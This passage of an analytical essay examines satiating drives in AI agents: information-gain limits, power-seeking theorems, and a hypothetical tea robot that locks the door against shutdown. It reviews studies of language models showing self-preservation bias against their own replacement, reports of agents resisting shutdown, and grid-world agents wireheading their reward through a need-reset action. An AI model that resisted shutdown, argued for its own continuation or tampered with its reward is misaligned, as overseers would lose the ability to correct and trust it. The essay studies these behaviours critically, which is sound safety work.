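H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

For eight equally likely hypotheses, this is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same as for the eight murder suspects in the discussion of curiosity. The expected information gain from an observation is the expected fall in entropy. Over many observations the intermediate values cancel, as they do in the sum of rewards for eating, which leaves

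expected total gain = H₀ − expected H_T ≤ H₀

where H₀ is the entropy at the start and H_T the entropy after T observations. Entropy cannot be negative, so the agent can never expect to gain more than it was missing at the start.

The order of the investigation does not change this total. An agent that checks the eight suspects one by one, instead of halving the list with each clue, gains only 0.54 bits on average from its first check. It usually takes longer, but it also gains 3 bits in total, and after that it has no reason to investigate further.

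The word "expected" is necessary because evidence can mislead. An agent that gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1 has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If a surprising observation moves both probabilities to 0.5, its uncertainty rises to 1 bit. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) measure each gain by how far the agent's beliefs move, which can never be negative. They prove that these gains add up to the distance between the starting and final beliefs only on average. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the sum of the gains kept rising while the distance from the starting beliefs went up and down. So an agent rewarded for every movement of its beliefs can sometimes collect more than H₀ by changing its mind and changing it back.

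The average is also weighted by the agent's starting beliefs, which may be poor. If the agent gave the true hypothesis a probability of only 1/8, the average total in the real world could be higher than 3 bits. But it cannot exceed 8 × 3 = 24 bits, because the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/8 in the overall average and no other hypothesis contributes a negative amount.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that normally pursues its task reward but sometimes sets off on an "expedition" to learn something. The probability of an expedition rises with how much the agent expects to learn, up to a cap. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of exploring falls to zero in the long run without a designer having to lower a bonus on a schedule, and the agent's performance approaches the best possible.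 The agent's interest falls as it learns, which resembles satiation more closely than a bonus based on visit counts does, but the interest doesn't return unless the agent becomes uncertain again.

Cohen and colleagues' agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce, so it has infinitely many hypotheses. The limit still holds because the agent assigns much more probability to simple hypotheses than to complicated ones. If an agent gives its first hypothesis a probability of 1/2, its second 1/4, its third 1/8 and so on without end, the entropy of that distribution is only 2 bits. The agent is purely theoretical, since no computer could carry out all its calculations.

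#### How the limit disappears

Some richer sets of hypotheses do have infinite entropy. For example, an agent might be flipping a bent coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. However precisely it knows this number, it can always learn another decimal place. Sun and colleagues show that the total information the agent can expect to gain grows with the logarithm of the number of flips, reaching about 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. The total has no limit, but the agent soon learns so little from each flip that it would stop for almost any other reward.

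A world that keeps producing new things to learn can sustain a much stronger drive. Suppose that opening a lock with eight possible codes reveals another lock of the same kind, and so on forever. Each lock gives the agent 3 bits. The theorem still holds, but the agent's hypotheses must cover the codes of all the locks, so its starting entropy is infinite, and so is the limit. This is the mathematical version of Murayama's loop, in which each answer opens at least one new question.

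Sun and colleagues constructed a worse case, an endless row of slot machines in which later machines have more possible outcomes, so an agent can learn more from them. If new machines become available fast enough, the available information grows faster than any discount factor can shrink it, and even the discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the environment's "total information content", or at least its growth rate, must be limited.

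An agent could create uncertainty for itself to resolve, for example by shuffling a pack of cards and looking at the order. Under the definition that Orseau and colleagues use, it would gain nothing from this, because the order is random and reveals nothing about how the world works. But if a designer instead rewarded the agent for learning about the present state of the world, each look at a freshly shuffled pack would give it about 226 bits, and it could repeat this forever. The remedy is to count a rise in uncertainty as a loss, as Keramati and Gutkin do with a rise in hunger. Each shuffle would then lose the agent as many bits as it gains by looking.

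### Wanting things because they are useful

An agent may also pursue something that nobody rewarded it for, because it helps with almost any goal. This tendency is called an instrumental drive. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design, because it would try to protect itself and acquire resources. The robot cannot win games if it is switched off, and more computing power may help it win more of them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro explains that he calls these subgoals drives because they appear in a wide variety of systems. He also compares them to human and animal drives, as "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them".

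An instrumental drive pushes an agent to act, as hunger does, but it doesn't follow hunger's cycle of fading and returning. It has no set point, so how much an agent seeks depends on how much is useful for its goal. A robot that earns a point for every game it ever wins can always use more computers, while one that has to win a single game against a beginner seems to need very few, and none after the game. Whether the second robot would really stop acquiring computers is disputed.

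#### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Sceptics have suspected that fears of power-hungry AI come from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, which are rules that assign a reward to each state.

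If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 0.67, and one that can choose among n states gets n/(n + 1), so it gets 0.9 with nine states and 0.99 with 99. This kind of power quickly approaches a fixed ceiling, whereas empowerment grows by one bit every time the number of options doubles.

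The main result compares the choices at a fork. Suppose that going left switches the agent off permanently, while going right leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay. If these four endings have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards to them. The best reward is in one of the rooms in 18 of these and in the switched-off state in 6. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should therefore go right in three-quarters of the cases, even if it has no instinct for survival, because more of the endings are on that side. With 99 rooms, it should go right in 99% of cases.

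The general theorem allows for chance events and more complicated endings, but its guarantee is weaker than the count in this example. If the endings on one side include a copy of those on the other, the larger side is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the smaller side is. Turner and colleagues apply the idea to the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player walks into a ghost, the only ending is "game over", whereas staying alive leaves thousands of endings possible. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, although most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

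These theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe fully. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal agents. The strongest result about shutdown also assumes an agent that weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. In the theorems' example, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no general tendency to go right, because each direction leads to just one next state.

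The assumption that every rearrangement counts equally is harder to defend. Designers don't pick reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. The theorems show that an arbitrary goal usually leads to avoiding shutdown, but how often the goals designers actually choose do so is an empirical question.

The theorems also don't describe a drive for power that grows over time. The agent at the fork keeps its options open by going right, but only until it is ready to use one. It then walks to the best room and stays there, giving up the other two. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that discount future rewards very little tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

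### Endless effort for a small goal

A goal that takes a few minutes to achieve might still keep an agent busy forever. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for making one cup of tea by the end of the day. It makes the tea but is only 99% sure it has succeeded, because its camera might be faulty or the cup might contain coffee. It can check its work, and each check finds and fixes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

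| Checks | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

Every check gains something, although the gains from all the checks together will always total less than 0.01. If checking is free, a robot that maximises its expected reward therefore has a reason to check all day. It also has a reason to guard the cup, collect spare kettles and stop anyone from switching it off. Its effort has no stopping point even though its reward is capped at every step and in total.

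The argument assumes that effort carries no penalty. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the robot makes one and stops, because the second would gain only 0.0009. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, it would make only two more. Even a small penalty therefore works well against endless checking, but it works less well against a single drastic act. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that someone will switch the robot off before the tea is ready, and locking the kitchen door removes that chance for a penalty of 0.001. The robot locks the door because doing so gains 0.005. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty for locking people out, and for every other harmful shortcut the robot might find.

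Discounting helps when precautions delay the reward. If the robot is rewarded only when it hands over the tea, and a check takes one step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the tea is worth 0.99 now and 0.989 after a check, so the robot hands it over at once. With a factor of 0.999, it checks once first. But if the robot earns 1 for every step that a cup of tea is on the table, precautions don't delay the reward. With a factor of 0.99, its discounted future is worth up to 100 at every moment, so removing even a 0.1% risk of losing all of it is worth 0.1, both now and a year from now.

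#### Choosing among good-enough actions

Another reply is to stop maximising. An agent that accepts any plan above some standard has no need for a tenth check, but it could still pick an extreme plan that meets the standard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for avoiding this, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as the ways people make tea. It ranks them by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction, for instance the best 10%.

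This gives a guarantee that doesn't require the designer to list every harm. A quantilizer that picks from the best 10% of actions is at most ten times as likely as people are to take any particular action. If one person in a million would lock the kitchen door, the quantilizer would lock it at most once in 100,000 attempts. But the guarantee weakens as the designer asks for better results. An agent that picks from the best 1 in 100,000 could lock the door up to one time in ten. The factors also multiply if the agent makes a new choice at each stage of a task, so six choices from the best 10% could make a harmful sequence a million times more likely.

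Some critics consider quantilizers a dead end because modest goals can cause conflict too. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone who wanted to stop it. This is a fair objection to relying on modest goals, but it is less damaging to quantilizers, whose protection comes from imitating people who rarely do terrible things. That protection is therefore weakest on tasks people have never managed, where a very capable AI would be most useful.

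In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also find that limits on reward are not enough to prevent catastrophe. In their model, the designer's true preferences are scores between −1 and 1. The agent maximises an imperfect version of these scores that has a best outcome, so its reward can't grow without limit. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent still brings about a catastrophe, because the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make the imperfect version safe. In their example, a humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the whole world.

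In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from a mistaken goal, whereas the tea robot has the right goal but pursues it too far. They recommend limiting the agent's capability, and prove that the right limit both avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. They assume that the agent knows its environment and pursues one fixed objective exactly, so how far the proof applies to real systems depends on how closely they resemble such an agent.

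### Do present systems show instrumental drives?

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 language models for a tendency to protect themselves. Each model had to recommend whether to replace an AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. It answered once in the role of the current system and once, with the same scores, in the role of the replacement. It showed self-preservation bias if it recommended the system it was playing both times.

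Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. In the first role, models often invented costs of switching that they dismissed in the second. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better, and it persisted even when keeping the old system was an explicit security risk. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

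This is a failing in an adviser, but weak evidence of an instrumental drive. The "self" the models defended came from a few words in the prompt, and when those words changed, the same model argued for the other side. A student in a debating club also argues for whichever side is assigned, without wanting either to win. An instrumental drive should also serve a goal. If the goal is to do the company's work well, a system that reasons from that goal should step aside for a better system.

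Omohundro's robot protects itself because it works out that it can't win games once it is off, so more reasoning should strengthen an instrumental drive. In the test, more reasoning weakened the bias. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and for the small model Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. These results also make the bias look more like a hasty preference for the assigned role than a calculated plan to survive.

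Tests in which agents can act are closer to what Omohundro described, but they are also open to dispute. Migliarini and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schlatter and colleagues that AI agents resisted shutdown, and a reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who argued that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance. An agent told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown cannot always do both, and if it keeps working, it may have misjudged which instruction mattered more.

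A better experiment would keep the instructions the same but vary whether the agent must survive for its task to get done. In one condition, the agent would learn that another system will finish the task after the shutdown, and in the other, that nobody will. If the agent resists shutdown only when its task would otherwise fail, it is treating survival as a means to an end. If it resists equally in both conditions, across many unrelated tasks and roles, it may have a standing drive to stay switched on. Resistance that depends on the wording of the prompt would suggest neither.

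## Does building satiation into an AI prevent excess?

Designers could try to build a stopping point into an AI's drives. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2017 that agents should have several needs that work like hunger, each with its own set point. In 2024 he and Joel Pyykkö published eight test environments based on this idea. An agent can fail them by pushing a need far past its set point, pursuing one goal at the expense of another, or using up a resource it shares with other agents.

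### The case for several bounded needs

Pihlakas's main argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which he repeats with Kuriakose and Datta Gupta in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, is that in living things too much of something harms the need it serves. Likewise, an agent whose job is to keep 100 paperclips in stock does worse with 200 than with 100, so it has no reason to take over a factory.

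An agent with several needs also tends to balance them if its drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose it is 6 units short of both food and water, and can fetch only 6 units in total. Fetching only food leaves a drive of 36, while fetching 3 units of each leaves 18. If its drive were the sum of the unsquared deficits, every way of dividing its effort would leave a drive of 6, so it would have no reason to prefer a balanced split. For goals such as money, where no particular amount is too much, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, which favour balance in a similar way.

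Pihlakas regards set points as one necessary safeguard among several. They can't be sufficient, because an agent with a modest goal may still do anything to make sure it achieves that goal, as the tea-making robot did.

Earlier, in 2018, Ildefons Magrans de Abril and Ryota Kanai combined curiosity with a set point by adding a homeostatic term to a curiosity reward, so that the agent also had a reason to keep certain variables within limits. They reported that the agent gained more information with the term than without it. However, they were trying to improve exploration and did not test whether the term prevented excess.

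### An agent that can reset its own needs

The argument for set points concerns what the reward makes worthwhile, but a trained agent may not do that, especially if it has an easier way to relieve its needs. Wireheading means raising a reward signal by tampering with it instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether agents would do this to a satiating reward.

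The agents acted in small grid worlds. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned a task reward of nearly 1 if the agent was quick and as little as 0.1 if it was slow. The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open or close doors. Each need started an episode at 0.5 and grew slightly with every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1. Picking up the key, or opening or closing the door, reduced the matching need to about zero.

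The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the bonus at each step was the fall in the drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode, the bonuses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't fall below zero, the total bonus could not exceed 0.75, whatever the agent did.

In half of the main DoorKey runs, Metoyer let the agent set all three of its needs to zero by using one of its seven actions, which normally did nothing. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some runs included normalization, a standard procedure that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the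 end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. The result was even clearer in KeyCorridor, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball.

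#### Why wireheading was not the best policy

The agents could have earned more reward by solving the task. In the DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked, the median shortest route to the goal takes 17 steps. An agent that resets its needs once and then follows a route of that length solves the task on step 18, for a task reward of about 0.97. The reset adds 0.75, and at the slower growth rate the regrowth of the needs subtracts at most 0.03. The total is about 1.7, more than twice the maximum of 0.75 for a failed episode.

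Metoyer made this comparison with discounted reward for 200 layouts of each task. On every layout, some route that solved the task yielded more reward than any failure. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, the best routes used it once or twice and yielded at least 1.46, while the trained DoorKey agents averaged about 0.7. The reset had therefore stopped these agents from learning behavior that would have yielded more reward.

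The agents' actions were close to random, so they were not addicted to the reset either. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10% when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when their needs grew faster. Metoyer therefore says that PPO fails to learn the task, rather than that it learns to tamper.

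#### Why the agents failed to learn

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the reset lets random behaviour satisfy the agent's needs too easily. An agent acting at random presses the reset about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need climbs only to about 0.04 in that time and the drive stays below 0.01, so the agent collects nearly all the available bonus before it has learned anything. The trained agents' average drive was also low, between 0.02 and 0.04, and they earned 93 to 96% of the maximum bonus.

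The reset also stops the bonus from guiding the agent towards the goal. Without the reset, picking up the key for the first time lowers the matching need from about 0.5 to zero, which earns a reward of about 0.25, and opening the door earns at least as much. Seven steps after a reset, picking up the key earns only about 0.002.

But losing this guidance cannot be the whole explanation. With normalization on, agents that had no needs and received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with the reset, which could fill the satisfaction signal themselves, solved it in only 1 of 20. If the bonus had merely been useless, they should have done about as well as the agents without needs.

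Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from the reset drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. But of the 77 runs in which it later failed, only 7 showed signs that it had partly learned the task first. The agents seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning how to get back to it, rather than learning the task and then giving it up for the reset.

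A 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao, cited by Metoyer, provides some related evidence. In it, reinforcement learning locked language-model agents into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Unlike in Metoyer's tasks, however, the exploit in at least one of the study's tasks earned more of the reward that training was optimizing.

#### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a penalty each time an agent used the reset.

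| Penalty per reset | DoorKey runs solved | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 restored the task in every run, which surprised Metoyer, who had predicted 3 of 20. The telescoping sum helps explain why such a small penalty was enough, because it limits the bonus for the whole episode to 0.75, however often an agent resets its needs. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents used the reset about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, so they still gained overall. At 0.1, they would lose 2.7 for the same number of resets, more than three times the maximum bonus.

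With the penalty at 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still used the reset at least once per episode, and they learned more slowly than agents that had no reset. Metoyer also knew exactly which action was the tampering. A designer who does not know how an agent might reach its reward signal cannot set a penalty for doing so.

#### How far to trust the result

The difference between 71 and 2 solved runs is far too large to be due to chance. But all the evidence comes from one author, two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not test other values for one of those settings, a small reward for keeping actions varied, although the failing agents' actions were almost as varied as they could be. A different value might have let them escape the trap. The reset was also unusually easy to find, because it was available at every step and made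 up one-seventh of the agent's actions.

Metoyer reports writing down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, but no outside service confirmed the dates. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 turned out wrong, and Metoyer reports all of them. This supports the claim that the predictions came first, since somebody inventing them afterwards would have little reason to include wrong ones. The predictions did not include the calculations showing that solving the task was the best policy, since Metoyer did nearly all of those after the experiments.

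### What a cap on the bonus changes

Besides using the reset, an agent could exploit the needs by dropping the key and picking it up again, since each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer calls this farming. In DoorKey with normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. No agent farmed at the slowest growth rates, but agents farmed in 9 of 20 runs at a rate of 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30.

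Farming the key lost agents reward because their needs for new views and for opening doors rose almost to their maximum in the meantime. In the runs with the fastest growth, agents that farmed ended up with a total bonus of between −1.5 and −1.3 per episode, when they could have earned more by solving the task. In KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them later stopped, and every run solved the task.

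For comparison, Metoyer trained agents with a bonus that gave a fixed amount for each event and never ran out. They farmed in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode for a total bonus of about 77. Solving the task is worth at most 1 and ends the episode, so farming is the better strategy under this reward. Satiating agents with the same learning settings never farmed. The cap on the bonus therefore made a difference, because it meant that endless repetition was no longer the best strategy.

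#### Satiation and exploration

Satiation was less useful for exploring. Metoyer compared agents that had only the need for new views with agents that received an episodic bonus for new views. Agents with the episodic bonus found a solution in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the satiating reward found one in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. On a larger grid, the counts were 8 with the episodic bonus, 6 with the slower-growing need and 0 with the faster-growing one. The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance.

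One possible reason, judging from the formula, is that the reward for new views soon runs out. If the need starts at 0.5 and regrowth is ignored, the first five new views give rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and the sixth gives none. An agent with an episodic bonus gets the full amount for every new view. Diminishing rewards are expected from a drive that satiates, but they are a disadvantage when the goal is many views away. They do not explain why faster regrowth, which should renew the agent's interest, made the results worse.

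Metoyer also tested whether agents with all three needs benefited when those needs returned after being relieved. Agents whose needs returned took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs stayed down. The difference was not significant, so the feature that made the bonus resemble an appetite, the rise of a need after a pause, had no measurable benefit. The bonus had helped because it rewarded agents for picking up the key and opening the door, which the designer already knew were steps towards the goal.

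### Language models with a target to keep

Metoyer's agents had to learn everything from rewards, but a language model can read instructions, so a designer might tell it how much is enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did most of the work during a week-long hackathon and revised the paper in 2026. They ran ten trials of each task, each 100 steps long.

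In the central task, the model managed the level of something inside its imaginary body. At every step, the level rose or fell at random by a few units, and the model replied with a whole number of units to consume. This number could be zero but not negative, so when the level was too high, the model had to wait for random changes to lower it. Larger deviations from the target in either direction were penalized, but small ones were not. The model also earned a separate reward for consumption. It received its rewards as text after each step, and its weights did not change.

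A second version had two such levels, each with a target of 100, and the model gave one number for each. The levels did not affect each other and supplies were unlimited, so this should have been no harder than doing the first task twice. In a third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals. More was always better, but each extra unit given to a goal earned less than the one before, so an even split was best. In the last task, the model harvested potatoes, which grew back faster the more it left in the ground.

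| Task | Good behaviour | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Stay near the target | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Keep both near their targets | Often pushed one far above its target | Often pushed one far above its target |
| Two open-ended goals | Divide the units evenly | Often put everything into one goal | Often put everything into one goal |
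| Renewable potatoes | Take a steady, sustainable harvest | Harvested too little, often in a repeating cycle | Harvested too much and slowed regrowth |

The failures often came after a competent start. In one trial with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both within a few units of their targets for about 40 steps. It then began to consume the second resource when it already had enough, and finished 227 units above the target. In another trial it finished 10,978 units above. In a trial with two open-ended goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to giving the first goal all 10 units in each of the last 90 steps. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent every failure. Pihlakas and colleagues add that some trials went well to the end, but a model that started to fail usually did not recover.

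#### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation, in which an agent pursues one quantity without limit. One explanation they consider is that the models fall back on maximising when uncertain. Another is that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions.

The most extreme trial fits the second explanation better. Over five consecutive steps, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units of the second resource. Near the end, it was consuming 310, 315, 320 and 325, with a few interruptions. Nothing limited how much it could consume, so a model trying to maximise the level could have consumed a million units at once. It seems to have been counting up in fives. In the potato task, the same model settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes over and over, even when the field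 was full.

Removing the earlier answers would test this. The models did not need them, because the current levels were enough to choose the next action. If a model that saw only the current levels stayed near its targets for 100 steps, the drift came from imitating itself. If it still consumed far too much, something closer to a preference for more would be the likelier cause. *BioBlue* also favours the explanation based on repeated patterns in a revised abstract, but acknowledges that nobody knows why the failures occur only with several objectives.

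The test also rewarded consumption, so a model that consumed a little too much may have been responding to that reward, which would be a flaw in the test rather than a failure of the model. The reward does not explain the extreme trials well, because the penalty for excess applied at every step and the model could read it.

#### How often did the models fail?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified failures partly by reading the records and labelling them by hand, and they do not report overall scores. They have a good reason not to average the trials: one run may overshoot on the first level from step 40 and another on the second from step 70, and an average would make both look milder than they were. But they could still have counted the failed trials. Without that count, and a rule for identifying failures that other people could apply to the records, readers cannot tell whether runaway consumption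 was typical or rare.

The results are also old, since several generations of models have replaced these two and newer models can carry out much longer tasks. The revised abstract does not name any newer models. The experiment shows that a language model can understand a target, keep to it for dozens of steps and then abandon it, but it is not evidence that current models do so.

### Protection beyond the reward

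Both studies support a limited version of what Pihlakas and Pyykkö propose. A set point removes the reward for excess, so an agent that learns and acts well has less reason to go to extremes. A set point does not ensure that the agent learns well, leaves its reward signal alone or keeps acting as it did at first, and each of these needs its own safeguard.

Drift is the easiest failure to guard against when the designer can measure the level. A separate, ordinary program could have checked each of GPT-4o mini's answers and refused any that took the level far above 100, which would have limited the overshoot to a few units instead of nearly 11,000. Such a check is much harder to build for an agent that runs a company, because nobody can say in advance what the right level of everything is.

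Because agents can learn poorly, designers need to test them after training. Metoyer's proof that the bonus could not exceed 0.75 was correct, as was the calculation that solving the task earned more reward, but a designer relying on the mathematics alone would have wrongly expected almost every run to succeed.

Nobody has combined the two experiments by training a language model on a satiating reward that it can also give itself. Metoyer speculates that such a model could fail in a similar way if training scores each attempt relative to others in its group, as Zhang and colleagues' method does. If the model could raise its score by declaring itself satisfied with its own work, that easy reward might compete with the rare reward for solving a hard problem. An experiment could compare three versions: one with no satisfaction signal, one whose signal depends on an outside check, and one that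 sets the signal itself. If the third did worst, as in DoorKey, the problem would extend beyond small grids.

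## Must a drive satiate to count as an appetite or a desire?

Metoyer's agents could set all their needs to zero with a single action, but this does not show that they satisfied themselves. A hungry man who swallows a pill that erases his wish to eat has not got what he wanted. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, uses the pill to separate two meanings of "satisfied". A desire is satisfied in one sense when the thing the person wanted comes about, and in the other when the desire ends in its normal way, which for hunger means eating and the bodily processes that eating sets off. The pill satisfies hunger in neither sense. Shaw also cites a joke Wittgenstein made against the idea that people want whatever would end their desire. If that were true, someone who wanted an apple but lost his appetite when punched in the stomach must have wanted the punch.

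In an animal, such a pill would leave the shortage of energy in place, so the hunger would presumably return. In Metoyer's agents, the number did not correspond to any shortage, so the pill and the meal were equivalent.

### Getting what you want and ceasing to want it

A desire can be satisfied, in the sense that the wanted thing comes about, without being satiated, and this happens often. A parent who wants a child to be healthy gets this every day the child is well, and wants it no less the next day. Shaw gives the example of an insatiable desire to eat, which the person fulfils by eating, though eating never makes it go away.

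Satiation can also happen without satisfaction. A diner orders fish, fills up on bread while waiting, and no longer wants the fish by the time he hears that the kitchen has run out. Shaw would probably say that the bread satisfied a broader desire to eat, which is fair, but the narrower desire for fish faded without being satisfied.

The diner loses nothing when the desire to eat fades, and this is typical of appetites. Shaw discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed. It seems wrong to say that Tom's desire was frustrated. The philosophers McDaniel and Bradley call it "cancelled", because a desire of this kind matters only while the person has it. The parent's desire is different, because if the parent fell into a coma and the child became ill, something the parent wanted would have failed to happen.

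It is also unclear whether satiation ends a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes occurrent desires, which are affecting a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Someone who wants new skates may go for days without thinking of them, and a well-fed person might likewise still have a standing desire for food. Some philosophers reply that a standing desire is only a disposition to form real desires. Either way, most desires that last for years never go through a cycle of satiation and return as hunger does, so satiation cannot be a condition for desire in general.

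### What is special about appetites?

Wayne Davis argued in "The Two Senses of Desire" (1986) that the word "desire" covers two attitudes, which he called volitive and appetitive desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, explains the difference with a case from Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning longs to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart he visits him instead. He wants to visit in the volitive sense, since he chooses to and has a reason. His appetitive desire is for the walk, the only option that appeals to him.

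Davis held that appetitive desires influence volitive ones but not the other way round. The man's longing for a walk gives him some inclination to go, but his decision to be kind does not make the visit attractive. Value judgements and reasons affect volitive desires, whereas argument cannot make a full person hungry.

None of this mentions satiation. Heathwood complains that the word "appetitive" is too narrow, because people find job offers and election victories appealing in the same way as water or a cigarette. Hunger combines appeal with a cycle of lack and consumption, but either can occur without the other. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that makes a person wake each morning with a powerful desire for another injection, though the injection itself is neither pleasant nor painful. The desire has a regular cycle, but Heathwood counts it as a mere disposition to act, since the injection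 holds no appeal. Warren Quinn imagined a man whose disposition has neither the cycle nor the appeal. He turns on every radio he sees that is off, for no further reason.

An appetite in the sense used for hunger has to satiate, because that sense is defined partly by a cycle that includes satiation. But a drive that never satiates could still be an appetitive desire in Davis's sense, if its object appeals to whoever has the drive. In artificial agents, it is much harder to establish that the object appeals to the agent than that the drive follows the cycle.

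### Leaking jars and the lust of the mind

Plato would have found it strange to say that a drive that is never full is not an appetite. In the *Gorgias* (493–494), Socrates compares two men who each fill many jars with wine, honey and milk that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once they are full he can stop worrying about them. The other's jars leak, so he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer terribly. Socrates thinks the second man's life is plainly worse, but his opponent Callicles prefers it. Callicles says that a man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life needs as much as possible flowing in.

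The disagreement between Socrates and Callicles resembles the one about how to reward an artificial agent for eating. Socrates counts each leak as a loss, so the man with the leaky jars works only to stay where he was. Callicles counts only the pouring, so a bigger leak is an advantage. Likewise, an agent that gains reward by eating and loses none by getting hungry benefits from starving itself.

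Plato's leaking jars can still be filled, however, even though they empty again. The man's appetite therefore has a set point, and it differs from ordinary hunger mainly in how fast it returns. The image is better evidence that people have long worried about excessive appetites than that an appetite can exist without a level at which it would stop.

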